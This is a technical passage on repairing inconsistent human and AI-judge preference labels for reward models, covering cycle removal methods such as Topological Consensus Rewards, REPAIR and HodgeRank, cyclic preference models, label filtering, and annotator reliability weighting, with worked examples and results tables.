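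Minimal change looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels or, if the labels have strengths, the smallest total strength. These are four of the six possible rankings:

| Ranking | Labels it contradicts | Total strength contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 1 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 2 |
| A, C, B (least squares) | B over C, C over A | 2 |

The first two rankings tie. One puts A first and the other puts C first, and the three labels give no reason to prefer either. A program will still return one of them, perhaps the one it tried first, and the reward model then learns a preference that came from the program. To choose on better grounds, the developer needs outside information, such as another annotator's labels or a reward model they already trust.

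As with probabilities, least squares suits small errors in every answer, and minimal change suits a few slips. Suppose each label independently points the right way with probability p. A ranking that contradicts k of the m labels then has likelihood

p^(m − k) × (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.8, each extra contradiction makes a ranking a quarter as likely, so the most likely ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest labels. This is called the Kemeny ranking.

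### Finding the smallest repair

Researchers usually draw the labels as a graph, with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle. The arrows that point against the Kemeny ranking form the smallest such set. Dropping or reversing them leaves labels that fit the ranking.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, point out that finding the smallest set is NP-complete, so it is hard in the same sense as repairing probabilities in general. Cycles overlap, and the smallest change that breaks one may leave another that takes a larger change to break, so a program can't treat them one at a time. Checking every ranking works only for short lists. Four responses have 24 possible rankings, eight have 40,320, and twenty have more than two billion billion.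 Preference data rarely include more than eight responses to a prompt, so a developer can usually check every ranking.

A fourth response can make a repair much more informative. Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C, D, and the annotator labels all six pairs correctly except for preferring D to A.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins minus losses, all labels | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wins minus losses, without "D over A" | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

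Bradley–Terry ranks the responses by their number of wins, so it ties A with B and C with D. Only the true ranking contradicts just one label, so minimal change recovers an order that fitting alone would lose. From the labels alone, this ranking is still a guess. If each label is right with probability 0.8 and all 24 rankings were equally likely beforehand, it has a 31% chance of being the true one, and A has a 51% chance of being the best response.

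Most other single errors are harder to correct. If the annotator had reversed two neighbours, such as B and C, the labels would fit the ranking A, C, B, D and contain no cycle. If the wrong label had been C over A, then A, B and C would form a cycle with three equally small repairs. The same would happen with B, C and D if the wrong label had been D over B. Of the six possible single errors, three create no cycle, two can be repaired in several equally small ways, and only the one between the best and worst responses has a unique smallest repair.

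### Topological Consensus Rewards

Most tests of these repairs use AI judges, which can compare every pair of responses cheaply. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges on sets of four responses from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each set contains one preferred response and three rejected ones. GPT-5.2's labels contained a cycle in 5.0% of sets, and DeepSeek-V3.2's in up to 8.2%. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 62.5% of sets.

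These rates depend heavily on the number of responses. Hu and colleagues used ten responses per question and found cycles in 64% of cases when GPT-4o judged answers to programming problems and in 38% when it judged answers to mathematics problems. There are 120 possible groups of three among ten responses, but only 4 among four responses. If 2% of those groups formed cycles, there would be an average of 2.4 cycles among ten responses and 0.08 among four.

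Liu and colleagues then used a greedy form of minimal change, which they call Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), to train language models. It has four steps:

1. The judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt and answers "better", "worse" or "tie". A tie adds no arrow to the graph.
2. The program builds a ranking. It moves any response that no other beats to the front, and any response that beats no other to the back. If there are none of either, it takes the response with the most wins minus losses and puts it next from the front. It then repeats the process with the remaining responses.
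3. It drops every label that contradicts this ranking.
4. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining labels, which the program rescales so that every group of responses has the same average and spread.

The language model trains directly on these rewards, without a separate reward model. The repair takes less than a millisecond for groups of up to eight, while the judging takes 1 to 10 seconds.

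The greedy ranking is not always the best one. In the example with the wrong label "D over A", A and B tie at the second step. If the program takes A, it finds the true ranking. If it takes B, the other three responses form a cycle, and the program drops two labels and ranks B first. An exact search of the 24 rankings would avoid this.

#### Why dropped labels tend to be wrong

The argument for TCR is that wrong labels belong to more cycles than correct ones. Suppose a judge wrongly prefers the worst response to the best. For every response in between, two correct labels complete a cycle with the wrong one. A correct label can belong to a cycle only if another label is wrong. If each label is right with probability p, a wrong label between responses far apart in the ranking belongs to roughly p/(1 − p) times as many cycles as a correct label, or about four times as many when p is 0.8.

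Liu and colleagues checked this in simulations with 8 to 12 responses. On average, 85% of the labels that the greedy method dropped were wrong, compared with 20% of all labels. This share rose from 76% with eight responses to 92% with twelve, as one would expect if long-range errors are the easiest to find. They didn't simulate sets of four, the size they had used to measure how often judges produce cycles.

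#### What the repair gained

In the main experiment, an AI judge compared responses to 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and Liu and colleagues used the results to train a 14-billion-parameter model. Other AI models graded this model on three benchmarks. Arena-Hard measures how often the trained model's answers win, and the other two give scores.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | WritingBench |
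|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each response | 48.4 | 7.93 | 8.12 |
| Win rate, cycles left in | 51.6 | 7.58 | 8.44 |
| Elo rating | 52.0 | 7.87 | 8.32 |
| TCR | 52.9 | 8.06 | 8.56 |

The win rate is the fair baseline for the repair because it uses the same kind of labels. If the win rate counts a tie as half a win, TCR gives the same rewards as the win rate in every group without a cycle. The gain of 1.3 points on Arena-Hard would then have to come from the minority of groups with a cycle.

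Each method had five training runs, and the Arena-Hard scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap of 1.3 points or more about 9% of the time. The evidence for TCR looks stronger in a second experiment, where it had the higher win rate with all four judge prompts, by between 0.8 and 1.7 points. The improvement on MT-Bench's first turn was also much larger than the variation between runs. With an 8-billion-parameter model and another training algorithm, TCR led by only 0.6 points on Arena-Hard and had a marginally higher win rate on WritingBench.

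HodgeRank, another repair method, scored 52.5 on Arena-Hard, too close to TCR's score to tell the two apart with five runs. Reversing suspect labels instead of dropping them scored 51.0, slightly worse than leaving the cycles in. Liu and colleagues conclude that dropping is safer, because reversing a correct label trains the model on a false one.

#### Errors that leave no cycle

Repairing cycles can find only a few of a judge's errors, as its accuracy and cycle rate show. With the judge prompt from the main experiment, the judge picked the preferred response in 85.7% of comparisons and produced cycles in 6.7% of sets of four. If the other 14.3% were independent errors, equally likely on every pair, about 34% of sets would contain a cycle. Ties and differences in difficulty between prompts explain some of the gap between 6.7% and 34%, but most of the errors are probably consistent with one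 another. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer produces no cycles, because its labels fit a ranking perfectly.

A judge can also have a low cycle rate because it often answers "tie". Of the four judge prompts, the one with the lowest accuracy (76.8%) also had the lowest cycle rate (2.3%). Prompts that lead to more ties leave fewer labels that can form cycles, and a judge that always answered "tie" would produce no cycles.

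### Denoising and REPAIR

Before removing cycles, Hu and colleagues add up several judges' preferences for each pair of responses, so that an arrow's weight reflects how strongly the judges agree. In a step they call denoising, they use the same greedy algorithm to look for a set of arrows with a low total weight to remove. They then rank each response by how many others it beats, directly or through a chain.

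In the main test, a model wrote ten answers to each question, and three smaller models judged them. Denoising raised the average score of the judges' top-ranked answers across five benchmarks from 54.87 to 56.05. It also raised scores by 0.9 to 2.0 points when each of four judges worked alone.

| Judge | Average without denoising | Average with denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.04 | 53.33 |
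| Mistral-7B | 52.73 | 53.61 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.25 | 53.54 |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.07 | 55.02 |
| Three smaller judges together | 54.87 | 56.05 |

The gains are small, and Hu and colleagues do not report variation between runs, but the score rose on every benchmark in all five rows. Four of the benchmarks use programming, mathematics or research questions whose answers a program can check, which makes the results better evidence than a test in which one AI model grades another, at least for questions with a right answer.

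They also used the method to choose training data. For each of 5,000 prompts, it picked one of eight responses, and they trained two models on its choices. A reward model scored the trained Llama-2-7B at 67.17, compared with 66.14 when the training responses were picked at random. They didn't repeat this without denoising, so the gain may come from combining the judges rather than from denoising.

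Hu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true preferences with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of judges grows, provided that each judge gets each pair right more than half the time and that the judges err independently. For ten fully ranked responses and judges who are wrong 20% of the time, the theorem guarantees a 95% probability only with 167 judges, although fewer may be enough in practice. With that many, a simple majority on each pair would almost certainly be right and leave no cycles to remove, so the theorem supports collecting votes more than it supports deleting them.

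The third method, REPAIR, starts from human labels. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) used 14,800 comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two summaries. The labels needed little repair. In random samples of five summaries, 98.4% contained no cycle, partly because people had compared only some of the pairs. To give the method more cycles to repair, the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random, which lowered the figure to 87.6%.

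REPAIR gives each summary a win-loss rate, which is its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It ranks the summaries by this rate and generates a new set of labels from the ranking. The new set had no cycles and contained 30,900 comparisons, about twice as many as the original. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge summaries and tested it on 200 new cases.

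| Training labels | Agreement with people | Samples of five without a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 64.3% | 81.1% |
| 10% flipped | 70.3% | 91.9% |
| Flipped, then repaired | 70.1% | 95.4% |

The repair made the judge more consistent but no better at predicting what people prefer. The table has no row for the original labels, so it doesn't show how much harm the flipped labels did. If the model had already averaged out most of the random errors, the repair would have had little left to improve.

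Ranking by win-loss rate can also reverse labels that were already consistent. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and C to E, and make no other comparisons. B has one win and one loss, for a rate of 0. C has two wins and one loss, for a rate of 0.33. The method therefore ranks C above B, even though people preferred B to C and the labels contained no cycle. The rate ignores the strength of the opponents, whereas HodgeRank accounts for it and would reproduce all four labels exactly. A developer whose annotators compare only some of the pairs should avoid ranking by the raw rate, or at least leave labels unchanged where there is no cycle.

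A more consistent AI judge can be useful even if it doesn't agree with people more often. *Aligning with Logic* also describes tests of a sorting program that uses an AI judge to pick the better of two summaries, then uses the answers to skip other comparisons. Phi-3-mini agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-3.5-turbo, but it produced fewer cycles and its final rankings matched human rankings slightly better. This result matters for a program that relies on transitivity to save work, but it is less relevant to a developer who wants a reward model to reflect what people think.

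### Are the cycles noise?

The case for all three methods assumes a true ranking that the judge reports with errors. The simulations of TCR start from such a ranking, the theorem about denoising assumes that the true preferences contain no cycle, and the test of REPAIR used errors that the researchers had added. None of this shows whether the cycles in ordinary human labels are mistakes. If an annotator switches between criteria, or the labels pool people who disagree, the dropped label may be as accurate as the ones that remain. Liu and colleagues accept that TCR may then remove valid preferences, and suggest looking for cycles that recur across many prompts, which random errors would not produce.

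Criteria may matter for AI judges too. REPAIR asked ten models to judge summaries, first directly and then after writing out their reasoning. Reasoning lowered the share of cycle-free samples for every model, from 91.0% to 65.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 93.1% to 79.4% for DeepSeek-V2. Even so, agreement with people barely changed for Llama-3-8B and rose by 2 points for DeepSeek-V2. REPAIR suggests that a judge that reasons afresh about each pair may apply a different standard each time. Randomness in the written reasoning could have the same effect, and the experiment didn't separate the two explanations.

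### Models that keep the cycle

A developer who thinks the cycles are real can leave the labels alone and change the reward model. The General Preference Model gives each response at least two numbers. With two, x and y, the log-odds of preferring response i to response j are

x(i) y(j) − y(i) x(j),

multiplied by a factor that depends on the prompt. Put A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced points on a circle. With a factor of 1, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are all 0.87, so each response has a 70% chance of beating the next.

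In this arrangement, no response can beat all three. Each point beats only those in the half-circle running anticlockwise from it, and no half-circle contains three evenly spaced points. Four numbers per response are enough to represent such a winner in some cases. But *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* includes a proof that, for some cycles, the model cannot represent a response that beats every member, however many numbers it uses.

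The hybrid reward-cyclic model from the same 2026 paper adds an ordinary score:

log-odds = r(i) − r(j) + cyclic part.

A high enough score now lets one response beat every member of a cycle. HodgeRank splits preferences in the same way. In the earlier example, the strength of 2 for A over B consisted of a score difference of 2/3 and a cyclic part of 4/3. HodgeRank discards the cyclic part, while the hybrid model keeps it and can therefore reproduce all three strengths exactly.

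#### Results on constructed and ordinary data

The hybrid model's test data consisted of three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. Both models first learned to recognise the fourth response, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid learned to recognise the fourth response faster and finished with higher accuracy. A General Preference Model with two numbers per response never learned the cycle. The cycles were constructed in the same way as those of Zhang and colleagues, so the same caution applies to the results.

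The results on ordinary benchmarks are less clear. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the first version of RewardBench. With a small base model, the General Preference Model scored 82.3 and Bradley–Terry scored 74.9. With a larger base model, the scores were 91.9 and 90.6. The hybrid model paper reports smaller differences on RewardBench 2.

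| Reward model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| General Preference Model, better of two sizes | 56.4 | 70.1 |
| Hybrid, better of two sizes | 57.6 | 71.0 |

Removing parts of the hybrid model changed its score by about as much as the 0.9-point lead over Bradley–Terry, so that lead could easily come from details of the design. One reduced version scored 71.3 with Llama-3.1-8B, higher than either complete version. Representing cycles also can't raise a model's score on this benchmark, because the benchmark's labels put preferred responses above rejected ones and so never form a cycle. Any real improvement must have another cause, such as the extra flexibility of having several numbers per response.

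#### Training a language model without a single best answer

If preferences form a cycle, a language model has no best response to learn. Zhang and colleagues instead train it towards a Nash equilibrium, which is a mix of responses that no other response beats on average. With the strengths of 2, 1 and 1, and without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the equilibrium is C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each. HodgeRank puts A first, but C gets the largest share here because it beats A and loses only to B, which loses heavily to A. Keeping the cycle can therefore change which answer users see most often, and they may get different answers to the same question.

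Training with the General Preference Model also made answers longer. After three rounds with the larger reward model, answers averaged 3,249 tokens (word fragments), compared with 1,969 for Bradley–Terry. These longer answers beat a reference model's answers 41.5% of the time, compared with 38.6% for Bradley–Terry, but after an adjustment for length, Bradley–Terry led by 40.4% to 39.0%. With the smaller reward model, Bradley–Terry's adjusted lead was larger, 42.2% to 37.7%.

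With Gemma-2B as the reward model, the hybrid model led to a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for the General Preference Model. But the training schedule relied mainly on the ordinary scores. In round t, it multiplied the score difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The multiplier for the cyclic part was therefore 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third and last.

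## Discarding or down-weighting conflicting judgments

Projection and minimal change both leave a label on every question. A developer can instead delete the conflicting labels and train on the rest, as Topological Consensus Rewards does. Deletion is attractive because the developer doesn't have to work out the right answer, but they still have to decide which labels look wrong, and those labels are not a random sample.

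### What a developer can delete

Deleting a single judgment does the least damage. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the developer deletes "C over A". The other two labels still rank A above C, so the reward model learns much the same order as if the developer had reversed the deleted label. Other labels don't make up for a deleted probability in this way, because the model trains on each probability separately. If the developer deletes the 0.6 from the football answers, the model isn't trained on the 0.9 that minimal change could have replaced it with, and must estimate the probability from similar questions.

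Deleting a whole item (a prompt, its responses and all the votes on them) leaves a larger gap in the data, mostly on contested questions. Suppose three annotators judge each pair of responses and the developer keeps only the pairs with unanimous votes. A pair on which 95% of people would agree is kept 86% of the time, and an evenly split pair is kept 25% of the time. The split pairs that remain look as certain as the others because all three votes happened to match, which exaggerates the score differences that a reward model learns.

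Excluding an annotator discards all of that person's labels, good and bad. That makes sense for someone who clicks at random, but if the person is careful and has unusual views, the developer loses those views across the whole dataset.

To down-weight a label, the developer multiplies its training loss by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 has the same effect as deleting the label. A lower positive weight makes the label's effect on the scores smaller but doesn't change its direction. A label "A over B" with a weight of 0.1 still raises A's score relative to B's, and if no other label counteracts it, the model can eventually learn the same preference as it would at full weight.

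### Deleting items that divide annotators

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, collected about 6,000 samples for a benchmark of reward models and kept 3,725. Annotators wrote criteria for comparing two responses, which could be text, images, video, audio or 3D objects. Three annotators then judged which response was better by each criterion, or whether the two were equal. The researchers removed 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators could not agree.

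The larger cut therefore removed bad questions, which is easier to defend than removing disagreements. Since this was test data, the deletions didn't affect any model's training, but they mean the benchmark measures how well a reward model handles comparisons on which three computer science PhD students could agree.

Developers with one label per pair can't check whether annotators disagree, so they often compare the label with a reward model's scores. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that most task categories in open preference datasets contain a non-negligible share of labels that conflict with an independent reward model, and recommends filtering by reward. The conflict alone doesn't show whether the label or the model is wrong.

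### Letting reward models vote

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, developed an early way to correct and soften labels using several reward models. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot responses, with the data in a different random order for each model. For each pair of responses, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's under each model, then averaged the ten differences.

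For about 25% of the pairs, the models' average score was higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, a person asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a full paragraph of advice. The chosen response scored 5.86 lower on average, which gives it a 0.3% chance of winning under Bradley–Terry.

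The method relies on most labels being correct, because a model that has learned the common pattern doesn't easily fit the exceptions. The method will miss an error that most annotators make, and it may flag a minority's sincere preferences as mistakes.

As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. The last column of the table gives the score difference that a reward model should learn for each group if GPT-4 were always right.

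| Average score difference | Human labels that matched GPT-4's | Matching score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 500 pairs | 16.4% | −1.63 |
| Pairs near zero | 54.4% | 0.18 |
| Highest 500 pairs | 95.6% | 3.08 |

By this standard, about five in six of the 500 lowest-scoring labels are wrong. Deleting them keeps these errors out of training but loses the information they carry, while reversing them makes most of them right. For labels with scores near zero, keeping or reversing them gains little.

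Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest score differences did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful for training.

A softer correction, called label smoothing, changes the target instead of the winner. If p is the model's probability that the chosen response wins, the loss becomes

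loss = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p).

The loss for a soft label is lowest when p = 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the minimum is at a predicted 90% chance that the preferred response wins, or a score difference of 2.2. With an ordinary label, a larger difference always reduces the loss, even if the label has a low weight.

Finally, the researchers trained language models with the repaired reward models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of a model trained without the repair. When they reversed the lowest 10% of labels, the resulting model won 66% of the comparisons on harmlessness and lost 10%. It did no better on helpfulness, where it won 20% and lost 20%. The researchers also used GPT-4 to check the labels, so that check and this comparison are not fully independent.

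Reversing labels did worse than deleting them in the experiments on Topological Consensus Rewards. This may be because a cycle often contains several labels that could be wrong, while a strongly negative vote from ten models identifies a single suspect label.

### Filtering 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the same idea on a much larger scale. The developers collected 40 million preference pairs and repaired them mainly by deletion rather than down-weighting, discarding 14 million and training their main models on the other 26 million.

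People first checked a small set of labels, which the developers used to guide AI judges and to test a reward model. In the large automatic stage, the program kept a pair if the best reward model so far gave the recorded winner more than a 50% chance of being the better response. Otherwise, AI judges decided after seeing similar pairs that people had labelled. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, provided another test. The automatic stage covered only pairs whose original labels had not come from people, so most of the discarded judgments probably came from AI models.

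In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs didn't improve on the reward model trained on the initial data, but adding filtered pairs did. In the first round, filtering by people raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by AI judges alone raised it by 0.1.

Filtering by people also helped more when they had better information. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their filtering added 0.4 points. It added 1.1 points when they also had written guidance for each pair, and 3.2 when they had search engines and other tools in addition to the guidance. Each test used a different subset of the data, which alone could change the result by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be chance.

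The developers also trained an experimental model that used pairs from the discarded pool with the labels reversed. It scored 88.6 on average, compared with 85.8 for the main model of the same size. This suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong and that discarding the pairs wasted information. But benchmarks mostly record one preferred answer per comparison, so they can't show whether the reversals also replaced reasonable minority preferences.

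### Estimating each annotator's reliability

When several people have judged each pair, the developer can give more influence to the more reliable ones. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability without knowing any correct answers. They assume that each comparison has a true label (first response better, second better, or tie) and that each annotator has a fixed pattern of errors. For one comparison,

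P(true label given votes) ∝ P(true label) × P(vote 1 given true label) × P(vote 2 given true label) × …

Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time prefers response A, while two who are each right 60% of the time prefer B. If there are no ties and both responses are equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the more reliable annotator's judgment outweighs the other two combined.

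The program first assigns provisional labels based on the votes. It compares each annotator's votes with those labels to estimate the annotator's error patterns, uses the patterns to improve the labels, and repeats the two steps until the results barely change. Unlike coherence weighting of forecasters, which favors people whose own judgments are consistent, this method gives more weight to annotators who agree with others.

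Huang and colleagues then weight each comparison by how much the reliable annotators agree. If five annotators are equally reliable, the version of the formula used for the main results gives a 3–2 vote a weight of 0.51, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a unanimous vote 0.88, so even a 3–2 vote has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

The method also deletes every comparison it classifies as a tie, so it removes more than twice as many pairs as a simple vote. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, the share of ties rose from 12% under a simple vote to 29% with this method. In HelpSteer2, it rose from 12% to 32%.

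The deletions and revised labels seem to matter more than the weights. The table gives win rates for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 35.55 | 43.7 |
| Simple vote, least confident pairs deleted | 36.08 | 45.2 |
| Agreement weights only | 35.77 | 42.5 |
| Estimated labels only, new ties deleted | 37.48 | 45.4 |
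| Estimated labels and weights | 38.30 | 46.6 |

Weights alone barely changed the first score and lowered the second, but they helped once the program had also re-estimated the labels. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of revising labels from that of deleting ties, but deleting the pairs annotators felt least confident about produced about half the full method's gain on Arena-Hard.

Across two datasets, two models and three training methods, the full method raised 32 of 36 scores, and 15 of the increases were statistically significant. Ten of those 15 were with SimPO, a training method that had done very badly on the ordinary HelpSteer2 labels. All three training methods adjust the language model directly, so the results don't show how reliability weighting affects a reward model.

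Huang and colleagues describe the true label as a way to combine votes and say they don't mean to force a single correct answer on every comparison, but their calculation still treats disagreement as error. If one annotator always prefers the shorter response and everyone else prefers the longer one, the program would give that annotator a low reliability score, although their answers may be perfectly consistent. It could even count their vote for the shorter response as evidence for the longer one.

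### Measuring annotators against themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that scores the similarity of two texts to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same annotator. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They required a similarity score of 0.9 in PRISM, which contains repeated exchanges, and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which doesn't.

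| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Average gap across all pairs | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The 19.9% rate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the PRISM column. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the others would have to differ by almost 60 on average for the overall average to be 23.7. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs.

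Not all of these gaps are mistakes, either. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. People may have had good reason to rate the other responses differently. In 44 of the 65, the responses also came from the same AI model. These are the cases described earlier, most of which the researchers classified as non-attitudes. That category included all 18 conflicts over greetings and other generic exchanges, but none of the 18 over subjective questions, contested values or set tasks. Because the researchers selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, the 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves on a repeated item.

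The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of the pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, so a gap between their ratings could be correct. For example, a question about the personal details in a school's records averaged 51, and a question about how the school records grades averaged 28.

The stricter count is more useful. It classes 78 of the 673 pairs (11.6%) as strongly inconsistent, because their ratings differed by more than 30 points for equivalent prompts, or by more than 15 points in the wrong direction for prompts that were not equivalent. Even this count depends on one researcher's opinion of which prompts were equivalent. The two requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems averaged 80 and 65, so people in general may have seen a difference.

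### What happens when the inconsistent annotators go

To test the effect of filtering annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance for random prompts rated by the same person.

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it can also result from careful judgment. Suppose two people's ratings each have a variance of 1,000 across random prompts, and both people rate five prompts on one theme in order of severity. One gives 90, 90, 95, 100 and 100, for a ratio of 0.025. The other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, for a ratio of 1. A filter based on this measure would favour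 the first person, although the second draws finer distinctions.

The example also suggests one reason consistent annotators might look stricter. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those with above-median ratios. This figure is the gap between the two groups, although the paper's abstract presents it as the shift that filtering produces. Removing one of two equal-sized groups moves the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

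The filtering result also needs correcting. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and labelled the prompt harmful or not by majority vote, with 50 as the cutoff. They report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, however, the label flips on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half votes, and on 11 when only the less consistent half does. The reported figure probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or just under 18.7%.

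Both figures would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset, because majorities flip easily on borderline prompts. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose the prompts in *PluriHarms* to bring out disagreement, and aimed to take 64% of them from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. The simulation also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen halves of the annotators, which would flip some labels too.

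Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether filtering improves a reward model, and they call this an open question. Their results show that the choice of annotators can change the labels, but not that the filtered labels are better. A developer who applied this filter would get a stricter standard of harm, which may not be what the project needs.

### Whom or what to remove

Removing annotators may also miss the main source of the problem. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model of the inconsistency ratio, differences between themes account for about half of the variance it partitions, and differences between annotators for about 11%. The ratios vary smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators, so any cut-off is arbitrary, and a cut-off at the median deletes half the ratings. Rewriting or removing questions on the most inconsistent themes would probably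 reduce inconsistency more than removing annotators.

Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude one recognisable group. Traits did help predict the ratings themselves. Li and colleagues found that people who had encountered more toxicity online rated prompts as more harmful, while annotators who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ratings. These effects were systematic, though small compared with those of the prompts. Deleting the prompts on which people disagree would remove much of the evidence for these effects.

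Repeated items test an annotator more directly than the spread of ratings within a theme does. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each person's items repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 5% repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but that is enough only to catch extreme cases. If someone gives the same answer 80% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeats has a standard error of 9 percentage points. With so few repeats, a developer could reasonably exclude people who seem to answer at random and leave everyone else's weight unchanged.

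If the disagreement seems real, the developer can keep the conflicting judgments and change the reward model instead. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each response a probability distribution over ratings, which can have two peaks. Suppose half of the annotators would rate response A at 2 out of 10 and half at 9, while everyone would rate B at 5. The model can represent both opinions of A and still give it a 50% chance of beating B. An ordinary reward model could also learn the 50%, but its single score for each response would not show that people disagree about A but agree about B. One weakness of the distribution is that ratings from people with no opinion can also produce a second peak.

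## What each repair teaches a reward model

A repaired label can mislead a reward model about which of two responses is better, or about how much better it is. Only the order matters when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several responses, as Sun and colleagues argue. In the usual kind of training, the developer rewards the language model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour, and then the size of the gap matters too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for where such training ideally ends:

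new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(β × score).

Here β sets how strongly training favors high scores. Training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(β × gap), where the gap is A's score minus B's. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often and β is 5. With a gap of 0.41, which matches a 60% vote for A, the trained model chooses A over B 88% of the time. With a gap three times as large, it chooses A 99.8% of the time, so it almost never chooses B, even though 40% of people prefer it.

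Experiments have measured some of the errors that repairs add to the scores. The other errors have been derived rather than measured, so those results are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

### Projection alters sound answers

Suppose a form asks for the probability that a response contains a factual error, and then for the probability that its worst error is of each of k kinds. The first answer (the whole) should equal the sum of the others (the parts). Projection under squared distance changes every answer by the same amount, so if the parts exceed the whole, the whole rises by only 1/(k + 1) of the excess. If the whole is 0.6 and the parts sum to 0.9, the whole rises to 0.7 when the form lists two kinds of error, but only to 0.65 when it lists five.

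| Kinds of error listed | Whole after projection | Share of the excess that the parts absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 83% |
| 9 | 0.63 | 90% |

The form's designer has decided, probably without meaning to, which side the repair changes more. Lowering the parts by more than the whole rises helps if the detailed list inflated the parts, as unpacking tends to do, but it does harm if the annotator considered each kind carefully and rushed the first question. A developer can make the two sides share the excess equally by giving each part a weight of k, the number of parts. Repeating a question has the opposite effect to splitting it, because the repair then changes its answer less. For example, if the form lists two kinds and the annotator gives 0.6 for the whole twice, the whole rises to 0.66 instead of 0.70.

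If only one of the answers was wrong, the repair leaves k/(k + 1) of its error in place and shifts each correct answer by 1/(k + 1) of that error. With nine kinds, an answer that was off by 0.3 is still off by 0.27 after the repair, and nine correct answers are now off by 0.03 each. If the developer converts probabilities to scores using log-odds, these shifts matter most for unlikely events. Lowering a probability from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the log-odds by 0.41, but lowering it from 0.15 to 0.05 changes them by 1.21.

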